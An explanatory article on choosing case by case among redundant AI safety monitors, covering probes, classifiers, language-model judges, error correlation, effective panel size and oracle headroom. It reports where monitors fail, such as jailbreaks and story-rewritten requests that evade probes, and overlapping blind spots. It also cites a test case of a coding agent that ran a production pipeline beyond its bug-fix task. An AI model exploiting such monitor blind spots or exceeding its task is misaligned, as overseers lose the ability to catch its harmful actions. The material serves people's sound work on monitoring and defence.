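# Choosing case by case among redundant AI safety monitors and reviewers

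## The problem of choosing a monitor for each case

AI monitoring means checking the prompts that AI models receive, the outputs they write and the actions they take, to catch the harmful or mistaken ones. A *monitor* is anything that judges such a case. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, uses the word in this wide sense, which covers language models, rule engines and humans. Monitors err by either passing a harmful case (a *miss*) or flagging a harmless one (a *false alarm*).

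Operators often run several monitors that answer the same question about the same cases, because the monitors' mistakes only partly overlap. Such monitors are *redundant* in the engineering sense that they back each other up. If one monitor flags a prompt and another passes it, exactly one of them is right, and the operator has to choose which verdict to act on. If one monitor costs a thousand times as much as another, the operator has to decide which cases justify the expense. A *selector* is a rule that makes these decisions case by case. It is worth using only if it does better than the simpler policy of using the monitor with the best average record for every case.

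### Five kinds of monitor

Of the monitors that read text, small classifiers, which only label it, need the least compute. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough to check every incoming request. Larger versions handle harder prompts, and human reviewers take the cases where the models' labels remain uncertain.

An activation probe, a very small classifier, needs even less computation. It reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, instead of the prompt itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give figures from similar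 work at Anthropic. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model of 4 billion parameters.

A language-model *judge* is at the expensive end of the range. Kramár's team made one by combining each request with a fixed detection prompt, sending both to a Gemini model and reading the verdict from its reply. If the judge is about as capable as the model it monitors, checking every interaction can double the cost of running the service.

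Rule engines apply fixed conditions and involve no language model. Zanolini added one to a panel of language models that approve or block payments. It compares payment fields to check whether the payee and the amount match the order, a factual check whose result a cleverly worded email can't change. But a rule engine of this sort is narrow and can't assess, for example, whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous.

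Cases can also go to human reviewers. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used them to help label 32,460 conversations for testing safety classifiers. Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation, and their label stood if all three agreed on whether it was unsafe and which categories of harm it involved. People decided the remaining 12,327 conversations, about 38% of the total. Few operators could pay people to review that share of live traffic.

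### Why no monitor is best on every case

Some differences between monitors arise because one is stricter than another. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models (classifiers for unsafe content) and found very different balances between misses and false alarms. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 caught a large share of the unsafe content, but a much smaller share of their flags were correct. Other guards recognised safe content well but let too much unsafe content through. These differences may reveal little about what each monitor is good at, because an operator can often make a monitor stricter or laxer by changing the threshold at which it flags content.

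Strictness cannot explain everything, though. Kramár and colleagues tested sixteen classifiers on nine types of case, and the judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error. Yet one of their probes did better than the judge on harmful requests altered by known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The probe missed 3.33% of these requests and the judge missed 8.74%. When a language model had rewritten harmful requests as stories, the probe did worse, missing 35.50% while the judge missed 20.65%. A stricter threshold on the probe would lower both of its miss rates together, so a difference in strictness alone would not produce this reversal, and the two monitors seem to be good at catching different types of attack.

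A monitor can also lead by a wide margin overall and still trail in some categories of harm. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared Iris, a new classifier from the company Reflection, with seven open models, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and the runner-up caught 66.1%. But on requests about chemical weapons, Iris caught 61.1% and the best other model caught 65.6%. Iris also trailed on cyber offence and illegal activities. On the *responses* of AI assistants, however, it led in all 14 categories. An operator therefore has to measure whether monitors complement each other on the material at hand, rather than assume that they do.

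Mo and colleagues argue against training a single model to recognize every threat, because different threats call for different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and these boundaries interfere with each other inside one model. Their example is an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission, which breaks the rules for agents but doesn't look like harmful content or a cyberattack in the usual sense.

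### Rice's formulation

The general problem is older than language models. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, set it out in a Purdue University report that later writers usually cite by its 1976 publication, and researchers who build portfolios of solvers for hard combinatorial problems developed most of the vocabulary. Applied to monitors, it needs four pieces of notation:

- *x* is a case;
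- *m* is a monitor;
- *p(x, m)* is the performance of monitor *m* on case *x*;
- *s(x)* is the monitor that selector *s* picks for case *x*.

The task is to find the selector for which the average of *p(x, s(x))* over all cases is highest.

The choice of monitor depends on what *p* measures. The simplest *p* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Operators rarely see them that way. In their overall error, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss rate, because real attacks are rare and the team wanted to flag almost no innocent users. They also gave it twenty-five times the weight of the false-alarm rate on harmless questions that resemble attacks. With other weights, a different monitor might score best. An operator can also subtract the cost of running the monitor from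 *p*.

A selector cannot look up *p(x, m)* for a new case, since that would require already knowing the right answer. It has to estimate it from *features* of the case, such as the prompt's length, language or topic. In *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) stress that features must be informative and take little computation. They also distinguish choosing one algorithm for a whole set of problems from choosing one for each problem. Only the second requires features, because the first can be done by testing all the candidates on a representative sample and keeping the best.

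The *single best monitor* is the one with the best average performance on the whole set, and it is the baseline that any selector must beat. The *oracle selector* is a hypothetical selector that is right exactly when at least one monitor is right. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) defines the oracle for classifiers in the same way, as a selector that picks a classifier that labels the case correctly if the pool contains one. *Headroom* is the difference in performance between the oracle selector and the single best monitor.

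Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection*, write the corresponding definitions for algorithms very compactly. Carried over to monitors, with higher performance counting as better, they come to this:

- single best monitor: the maximum over *m* of the average over *x* of *p(x, m)*;
- oracle selector: the average over *x* of the maximum over *m* of *p(x, m)*.

Choosing the best model on each question and then averaging the scores can give a much higher result than averaging each model's scores first and then choosing the best model. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) illustrates this with two questions and two language models. One model always answers the first question correctly and never the second, and the other model does the reverse. Each model averages one half, so the best single model scores one half. Choosing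 the better model on each question gives a score of 1. The headroom, which is the difference between these two scores, is therefore one half. If both models had succeeded on the same question, each would still average one half, but the headroom would be zero.

### A running example

Suppose an operator has two monitors, A and B, and 10,000 cases, of which 200 are known to be harmful and 9,800 are known to be harmless. The figures are invented, but harmful cases are typically rare.

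| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless cases | 50 | 150 | 100 | 9,500 | 9,800 |

Monitor A misses the 40 harmful cases that only B flags and the 10 that neither flags, for a total of 50 misses. It also raises false alarms on the 50 harmless cases that both flag and the 150 that only A flags. Those 200 false alarms bring its total to 250 errors. Monitor B has 30 + 10 = 40 misses and 50 + 100 = 150 false alarms, or 190 errors.

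B is the single best monitor. It has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than A, so it stays ahead however an operator weighs the two. But an operator who switched both monitors off and passed everything would make 200 errors, all of them misses. Judged by total errors, monitor A is worse than no monitor and monitor B is barely better, even though B catches 160 of the 200 harmful cases. When harm is this rare, the total mostly counts false alarms, so it is useful to count misses and false alarms separately.

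The oracle selector would be wrong only where A and B are both wrong, which happens on the 10 harmful cases that neither flags and the 50 harmless cases that both flag. That is 60 errors against B's 190, so the headroom is 130 errors, or 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. These are the 30 harmful cases that A catches and B misses, plus the 100 harmless cases that B flags and A passes. How many of these errors a real selector could avoid depends on the information it has when it chooses.

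### Three points at which to choose

People use "selection" and "routing" for decisions made at different times and with different information, and the literature classifies these methods inconsistently. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats routing, which picks one model for each query, as separate from cascading, which tries a cheap model and moves on if the answer looks poor. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) groups cascades with methods that merge the finished answers of every model. For monitors, it is safer to distinguish these decisions by what has already run when the choice is made.

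**Before any monitor runs**, the selector has only the case and whatever the operator knows about the monitors in general, such as their cost and their past record on similar material. In the running example, the estimated chance of harm is 2% based on the totals alone. Features of the case may help the selector refine that estimate and decide which monitor to trust. Choosing at this stage can avoid the expense of running monitors that aren't needed. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes such a selector, a simple "gate" that looks at every input and sends it to a cheaper model whenever that model is good enough.

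**After one verdict**, the selector can also use that verdict, and often a score for the monitor's confidence, to decide on *escalation*, which means passing the case to a more expensive monitor or to a person. A single verdict can change the estimated chance of harm considerably. Monitor A flags 350 cases, of which 150 are harmful, so a flag raises the chance of harm from 2% to about 43%. It passes the other 9,650 cases, of which 50 are harmful, so a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. Kramár's team accepted a probe's verdict when the probe's score was very low or very high, and called a language-model judge when the score was in between. The drawback, as *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* points out, is that the first model in a cascade has to run on every input.

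A selector that chooses after every monitor has given its verdict has the most information, but the operator has had to run every monitor. A and B agree on 9,680 cases and disagree on 320, so choosing between them changes the outcome only in those 320. Seeing both verdicts still does not reveal which one is correct. Some computational problems have solutions that anyone can check once a solver has found them, but a verdict of "harmless" seldom comes with a proof.

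Working systems mix these decisions. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic, a probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two verdicts into a final score, a weighted average that gives slightly more weight to the probe.

The distinction matters when reporting how well a selector did. Chen observes that benchmarks for choosing among language models often compare a selector that picks one model in advance with an oracle that sees every model's answer and counts as correct if any of them is. The oracle has more information and often more chances to succeed. A selector that scores below it may have chosen badly, or may have chosen about as well as possible without seeing the answers.

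## Measuring how far the monitors' errors overlap

To find out how well two monitors complement each other, an operator runs both on the same cases, compares their verdicts with trusted labels and counts how often each is right where the other is wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, start from a two-by-two table of this kind. For the running example, with harmful and harmless cases added together, the table looks like this:

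| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,620 | 130 | 9,750 |
| A wrong | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Total | 9,810 | 190 | 10,000 |

Dividing each count by 10,000 gives four shares. Call the share where both monitors are right *S* and the share where both are wrong *W*. *R* is the share where only the first monitor is right, and *Ω* is the share where only the second is right. Then:

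- the first monitor's accuracy is *S + R*;
- the second monitor's accuracy is *S + Ω*;
- the better monitor's accuracy is *S* + max(*R*, *Ω*);
- the oracle selector's accuracy is *S + R + Ω*, since it is right whenever at least one monitor is.

Subtracting the third line from the fourth leaves *R + Ω* − max(*R*, *Ω*), which is min(*Ω*, *R*). So the headroom for two monitors is the smaller of two shares, the cases only the first monitor gets right and the cases only the second gets right. With A as the first monitor, *R* is 1.3% and *Ω* is 1.9%, so the headroom is 1.3%, or the 130 cases already counted in the running example.

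A high rate of disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee much headroom. A and B disagree on 320 cases. If B were right on all 320, A would add nothing, and if each were right on half of them, the headroom would be 160. So the possible gain from choosing between two monitors is larger when their accuracy is similar. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) reports that, for a given average accuracy, each extra point of difference in accuracy between two models lowers the largest possible gain by half a point. If two monitors are each right on 90% of cases, the limit is 10 points. If one is right on 93% and the other on 87%, the limit is 7, because the better monitor is wrong on only 7% of cases.

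The labelled sample has to include cases that neither monitor flagged. In the running example, both monitors passed 9,510 cases, 10 of which were harmful. An operator who labels only flagged cases, because reviewers look at those anyway, will record none of these shared misses.

### The phi coefficient

Monitors that make many errors will share some of them by chance. The *phi coefficient* measures how far the overlap goes beyond that. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two columns of ones and zeros that record whether each monitor was wrong on each case. In terms of the four shares:

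phi = (*S* × *W* − *R* × *Ω*) / √[(*S* + *R*)(*Ω* + *W*)(*S* + *Ω*)(*R* + *W*)]

The brackets under the root are the first monitor's rates of being right and wrong, followed by the second's. Phi is 0 if the errors coincide as often as they would by chance, negative if they coincide less often, and 1 if the monitors are wrong on exactly the same cases. For A and B, phi is 0.26. A's 250 errors and B's 190 coincide on 60 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance (250 × 190 / 10,000).

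When two monitors' error rates are known, phi determines the headroom. If A and B kept their error rates but made their errors independently, the oracle selector would correct about 185 of B's 190 errors. With a phi of 0.26, it corrects 130.

The rate at which monitors agree is a poor substitute for phi. A and B give the same verdict on 96.8% of cases, mostly because most cases are harmless and both monitors pass them. Correlations between raw scores have a similar problem. Accurate judges all score good answers high and bad answers low, so their scores will correlate even if their errors are independent. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 language-model judges had a mean correlation of 0.49 on two benchmarks, but this figure doesn't separate shared errors from shared accuracy.

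### Why misses and false alarms need separate figures

The pooled phi of 0.26 hides a large difference between the harmful cases and the harmless ones:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless | 9,500 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0.28 |
| All | 9,620 | 130 | 190 | 60 | 0.26 |

A misses 50 of the 200 harmful cases. B misses 40 of the 200 and 10 of the 50 that A misses, a fifth in both cases. A miss by A therefore doesn't change the chance that B misses the same harmful case, and B is as good a backup as an independent monitor would be. On harmless cases, the two monitors share 50 false alarms, while chance would produce about 3. The pooled figure mostly reflects false alarms because 98% of the cases are harmless.

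Pooled phi can also understate how far the monitors' misses overlap, which is a more dangerous mistake. Suppose another pair of monitors has the same error rates as A and B, but all 40 of the second monitor's misses are among the first one's 50, while the false alarms overlap no more than expected by chance. Phi on harmful cases is 0.87, but the pooled phi is about 0.18, lower than for A and B. An operator who compared the pooled figures would prefer this pair to A and B, even though four times as many harmful cases get past both monitors.

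Pooling can also make a difference in strictness look like complementary skill. A monitor that flags everything and a monitor that passes everything never make an error on the same case. Their pooled phi is −1 and their oracle selector is perfect, even though neither monitor's verdict depends on the case.

A separate figure for harmful cases is less precise because those cases are rare. With 200 of them, a true phi of 0 can produce measured values anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.14. If 2% of traffic is harmful, an operator who labels random traffic needs about 10,000 labels to find 200 harmful cases.

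### From pairs to panels

With more than two monitors, the usual summary is the average of phi over all pairs. The *effective number of monitors* converts this average into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean phi)

where *k* is the number of monitors on the panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, derive it from the share of the panel that is wrong on a case. If all monitors have the same error rate and every pair has the same phi, the variance of that share is 1 + (*k* − 1) × phi times as large as it would be for *k* independent monitors. A smaller panel of independent monitors would have the same variance, and the formula gives its size.

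If phi is 0, the effective number is *k*, and if phi is 1, it is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1 / mean phi. A and B, with their pooled phi of 0.26, count as about 1.6 monitors. Ten monitors with that mean phi would count as 3.0, and a thousand as fewer than 3.9.

The formula is about variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives the exact ratio for raw errors only when the monitors' errors have equal variances, which generally means equal error rates. Hossain's team adds that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The comparison below shows this in their own experiments.

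### Measurements on panels of language models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. Kohli gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair, the judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

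The mean phi was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges would never raise that count above about 2.6. Any five of the nine already counted as 1.96 on average. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. On two further sets of sentence pairs, the panel did clearly worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Kohli used the correct labels to pick the best judge, which slightly inflates that judge's score, but the gaps are too large for this to explain them.

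Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The difference was especially clear when all nine real judges agreed, which they did on 319 pairs. They were right on 290 of those pairs (90.9%), whereas a unanimous verdict from independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

Part of the overlap may come from debatable labels. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample where annotators disagreed most, and on 22, fewer than half of the annotators chose the "correct" answer. Yet the effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli's breakdown by correct answer also supports reporting separate figures, since the effective number was 2.40 for pairs where neither relation held and 1.85 for contradictions.

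Hossain's team got a higher effective number of independent judges from weaker models. They gave each of five small open models two different prompts and treated the results as ten judges, which had to pick the better response in each of 1,133 pairs. The judges' mean error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth 3.5 independent judges. The team then compared this panel with three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on a shared set of 400 pairs. The frontier judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The ten open judges' majority vote was right 60.3% of the time, or roughly 69% excluding tied votes, which the team counted as wrong.

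Choosing a panel by its effective number would have meant choosing the wrong one, because the frontier judges make far fewer errors and their remaining errors tend to fall on the same pairs. Their advantage shrank on 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, where the three frontier judges averaged 71% individually and their majority vote reached 68.0%. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open judges did best on those pairs, with 71.3%.

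Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (*SynthAVE*, 2026) used 21 judges (seven model families with three prompts each) to check product data, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' mean error correlation was 0.36, close to Kohli's, and implies about 2.6 effective votes. But here the panel beat each of its members. An expert rechecked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none.

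| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models, 400 pairs | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models, 400 pairs | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.0% |

The Amazon result is biased in the panel's favor because the team accepted the data generator's label without human review whenever the panel's majority matched it. This settled 89% of the cases. A smaller audit found about 3% of the accepted labels wrong, so the bias is probably modest. Still, two panels with nearly the same effective number can differ in whether they beat their best member, so an operator has to test that directly.

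*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It compared pairs of models on two leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

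These percentages can't be compared with phi, which measures how often two models are wrong on the same question, whatever they answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that when models give different wrong answers, their disagreement shows that something is wrong, while a shared wrong answer goes unnoticed. Monitors that can only output "harmful" or "harmless" have just one possible wrong answer in each case, so all 60 shared errors in the running example look like agreement.

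### What the effective number implies for voting and for selection

If a panel has a small effective number, adding more monitors of the same kind will do little to improve its vote, and a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than the vote count suggests. Voting can even lose the benefit of a good monitor. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges made the majority more accurate, and weighting votes by each judge's accuracy only raised the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%.

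The effective number is much less informative for selection. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, so an oracle selector would have been right on 94.9%. That is 23 points above the best judge, even though the panel is worth barely two independent votes. Some of this gap is surely luck, since when nine judges choose among three answers, at least one will often be right by chance. But a mean phi of 0.39 clearly leaves many cases where the best judge is wrong and another is right.

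Even the full set of pairwise correlations does not settle the matter once there are three monitors. Imagine two panels of three monitors each, C, D and E, and four equally large groups of cases. The table shows which monitors are right on each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | C, D and E | only C | only D | only E |
| Second panel | none | C and D | C and E | D and E |

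Every monitor on both panels is right half the time, and phi is 0 for every pair, so each panel has an effective number of 3. Yet in the first panel, the majority is right on a quarter of cases and the oracle selector is right on all of them. In the second, both are right on three quarters of cases. The first panel is therefore much worse for voting, but a selector can gain more from it.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives the general reason: the accuracy of a three-way majority depends on how often all three are right together, which pairwise figures don't determine. In an extreme case of overlap from the same study, three language models that predicted share prices had an error correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from three independent voters.

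Researchers studying classifier ensembles encountered this problem long before language models. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of diversity, including the correlation between errors, and came to doubt that they were useful for building ensembles. In one of their examples, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the majority is always right. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the majority is always wrong, but a diversity measure based on how evenly the votes split is at its maximum in both cases. Many such measures have the same value when "right" and "wrong" are swapped, so they can't be used to distinguish a helpful split from a harmful one.

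In an earlier experiment with ten measures, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two tracked the accuracy of a majority vote reasonably well. One was the *double fault*, the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong (*W* in the notation above, or 0.6% for A and B). The other, the measure of difficulty, describes how unevenly the errors are spread over the cases. Shipp and Kuncheva were not surprised, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

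Hossain's team found a case where the effective number rises as the judges' decisions become less reliable. They altered the reference labels of up to 20% of a set of response pairs, choosing pairs where a group of judges with the same bias would back the wrong response. As the share of altered labels rose to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the accuracy of decisions supported by at least three quarters of the judges fell to 79.1%. When one group fails together and the rest disagree with it, that disagreement lowers the average correlation.

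An operator who wants to select among monitors should therefore examine the cases where only one monitor is right, not just the averages, and check whether anything distinguishes those cases. Finding many such cases is encouraging, but *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns that it proves only that complementary right answers exist, not that a rule can identify them before seeing the answers.

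### What makes errors overlap

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested, on ordinary software, the old assumption that separately made systems fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on one million test cases. At least two versions failed on the same test case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as the individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.

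The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, an assumption that fails when the computer's precision is limited. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one small program. One explanation they proposed is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. This could apply to monitors too, because a request whose harmful purpose is well hidden is hard for any monitor to judge.

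**Model family** is the most obvious possible cause of overlapping errors among language models, but the evidence is mixed. Kim's team found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more of their wrong answers. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a phi only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. Hossain's team found a strong family effect on one dataset and a slight reverse effect on another.

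The clearest family effect comes from a study of monitoring itself, Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), which compared 16 models on 2,904 records of AI agents working on code. The researchers had inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into real sessions, and each model scored the severity of the failure from 1 to 10. A model's *residual* is the reference score minus the model's score, and is the equivalent of an error in a yes-or-no verdict. The residuals of two Claude models correlated at up to 0.78, and those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.76. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

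In one of Apollo's examples, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made changes to production data that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rated it 7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rated it 5, and the older Sonnet 4.6 rated it 2.

Averaging the scores of different models consistently beat averaging several runs of one model. Averaging repeated runs cancels out random variation but keeps a model's tendency to score too high or too low, whereas the tendencies of different models partly offset each other. The best combinations of two and three models all included models from more than one company. But the correlation with the reference ranking rose only from 0.90 for the best single model to 0.91 for the best pair and 0.92 for the best trio, and Apollo chose these combinations using the same data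 it evaluated them on.

Apollo's main caveat is that its reference scores also come from models. A pipeline of several models produced the scores, using information about which failure had been inserted. The researchers reviewed 100 cases by hand and agreed with the pipeline in 99. A judge's measured performance therefore depends on how closely it agrees with the pipeline. The measured overlap is also affected, because wherever the pipeline is wrong, all the judges that were right appear to share an error. Random mistakes in the labels may not matter much. When Hossain's team flipped up to 10% of their own labels at random, the mean correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. A systematic bias in the pipeline could have a larger effect.

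Higher accuracy itself seems to make models' errors overlap more. Kim's team found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture. Hossain's team likewise found more overlap among frontier judges than among open ones, and a correlation of just 0.07 between judges from the two groups. Adding a weaker monitor of a different kind can therefore raise the effective number more than adding another strong one. On the 400 shared pairs, adding five open judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies were more accurate on their own, at 93.3%.

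**Prompt** changes seem to do little to reduce the overlap. Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the answers, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. In the Amazon study, three judges from different families reached 91.8% accuracy with one prompt each, while one family with three prompts reached 89.9%. An operator who can afford three calls per case should probably use different models before trying different prompts.

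**Training data** plausibly explains much of this overlap, but it is hard to examine because companies rarely disclose what they train on. A shared company or base model is only a rough sign of shared data. Kim's team found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the team knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Even monitors from different companies therefore need to be run on labelled cases to measure how far their errors overlap.

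**Shared evidence** can make monitors fail together even if their models have nothing in common. Two monitors that check a payment against the same outdated record will both be wrong. Zanolini found that when monitors read different records, requiring approval from two separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

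## Estimating how much of the possible gain is reachable

Headroom is an upper limit on what an operator can gain by choosing case by case. Real selectors usually gain only part of it, because some of the oracle selector's success comes from lucky verdicts that nobody could have predicted.

### Why the oracle selector flatters a panel

When the only possible verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless", the oracle selector is right on every case where the monitors disagree. Its accuracy can therefore be high even if the monitors guess at random. Five monitors that each flip a coin are all wrong on one case in 32, so their oracle selector is right on 96.9% of cases, but a real selector choosing among them would be right only half the time.

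The same thing happens if an operator adds a coin-flipper to monitors A and B. It would be right on about half of the 60 cases that both get wrong, so the oracle selector's errors would fall from 60 to 30. The headroom would rise from 130 errors to 160, even though the coin-flipper adds no information.

A judge is less likely to guess correctly when a question has more than two possible answers, but a larger panel makes it more likely that at least one judge will. For Kohli's nine judges, who chose among three answers, the oracle selector scores 94.9% and the best judge 71.8%. Nine judges answering at random would all be wrong on (2/3)⁹ of the items, or 2.6%, so their oracle selector would score 97.4%, which is higher than the real panel's score. Kohli's judges clearly weren't guessing, but the 23-point gap between the oracle selector and the best judge doesn't show how much of the difference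 between the judges reflects skill at different kinds of item.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* reports a similar case, in which eight small language models answered four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best model answered 60.7% correctly, and the oracle selector scored 91.3%. An oracle selector choosing among eight random guessers would have scored 90.0%.

### The ceiling for a selector that commits to one monitor

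Chen separates the part of the oracle's advantage that comes from seeing several random answers. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so each model has some probability of being right on each question. Carried over to monitors, let *p* be the probability that a given monitor is right about a given case. Then, for that case:

- the *single-commit ceiling* is the largest *p* on the panel, max *p*;
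- the *union* is the probability that at least one monitor is right, which is 1 − Π(1 − *p*) if the monitors' random variations are independent;
- the *premium* is the union minus the ceiling.

A selector that picks one monitor before seeing its verdict can never beat the ceiling, while the oracle selector reaches the union.

In Chen's example, ten models are each right with probability 0.1, independently of one another. No choice is better than any other, so even the best possible selector is right with probability 0.1 (the ceiling). An oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one is right with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651 (the union). The best possible selector therefore trails the oracle by 0.551 (the premium).

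The premium also equals the chance that the best monitor fails multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others succeeds. It is therefore large on cases where even the best monitor is unreliable and many others might succeed by chance. If the monitors' variations are not independent, the union can be anywhere from the largest *p* to the sum of all the *p*s, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For example, two monitors that are each right half the time have a union of 0.5 if they succeed on the same occasions, and a union of 1 if each succeeds exactly when the other fails.

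Chen measured the premium on real models using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models. The premium averaged 0.37 percentage points on GSM8K (school-level maths problems), 3.54 on MATH-500 (harder maths) and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Marking the same GPQA answers in other ways raised the GPQA-Diamond figure to as much as 6.63. The models ran at a low temperature, a setting that limits how much their answers vary, so the premium could well be larger for models whose answers vary more.

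An operator cannot measure any of this from a single run of each monitor, because every *p* then comes out as 0 or 1, so the estimated ceiling equals the union and the premium appears to be zero. If the panel includes language-model judges, the operator has to run them several times on the same cases. With few runs, the estimated ceiling still tends to be too high, because taking the maximum favours whichever monitor happened to do well.

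The premium is zero for a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text, but its headroom may still be unreachable. For example, a monitor that flags every prompt with an odd number of letters would never change its verdicts, and it would be right on many cases that a good monitor gets wrong. To use those correct verdicts, a selector would already have to know which cases are harmful.

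*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* therefore defines a tighter limit, which depends on what the selector can observe. The limit is the accuracy achieved by grouping the cases that look the same to the selector and using the monitor with the highest average accuracy in each group. No selector with the same information can do better. This limit is at least as high as the single best monitor's accuracy and no higher than the single-commit ceiling. An operator can calculate it only when the selector observes something simple, such as one of a few topic labels. If the selector observes the full text of a prompt, almost every case is its own group, and the averages are unknown.

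### How much of the headroom selectors have closed

The usual measure of a selector is the *fraction of headroom closed*:

(selector's performance − single best monitor's performance) / (oracle selector's performance − single best monitor's performance)

The share of the headroom closed is 0 for a selector that does as well as the single best monitor, 1 for the oracle selector, and negative for a selector that does worse than the single best monitor. In the running example, a selector with 151 errors would avoid 39 of the 130 avoidable errors, or 30% of the headroom.

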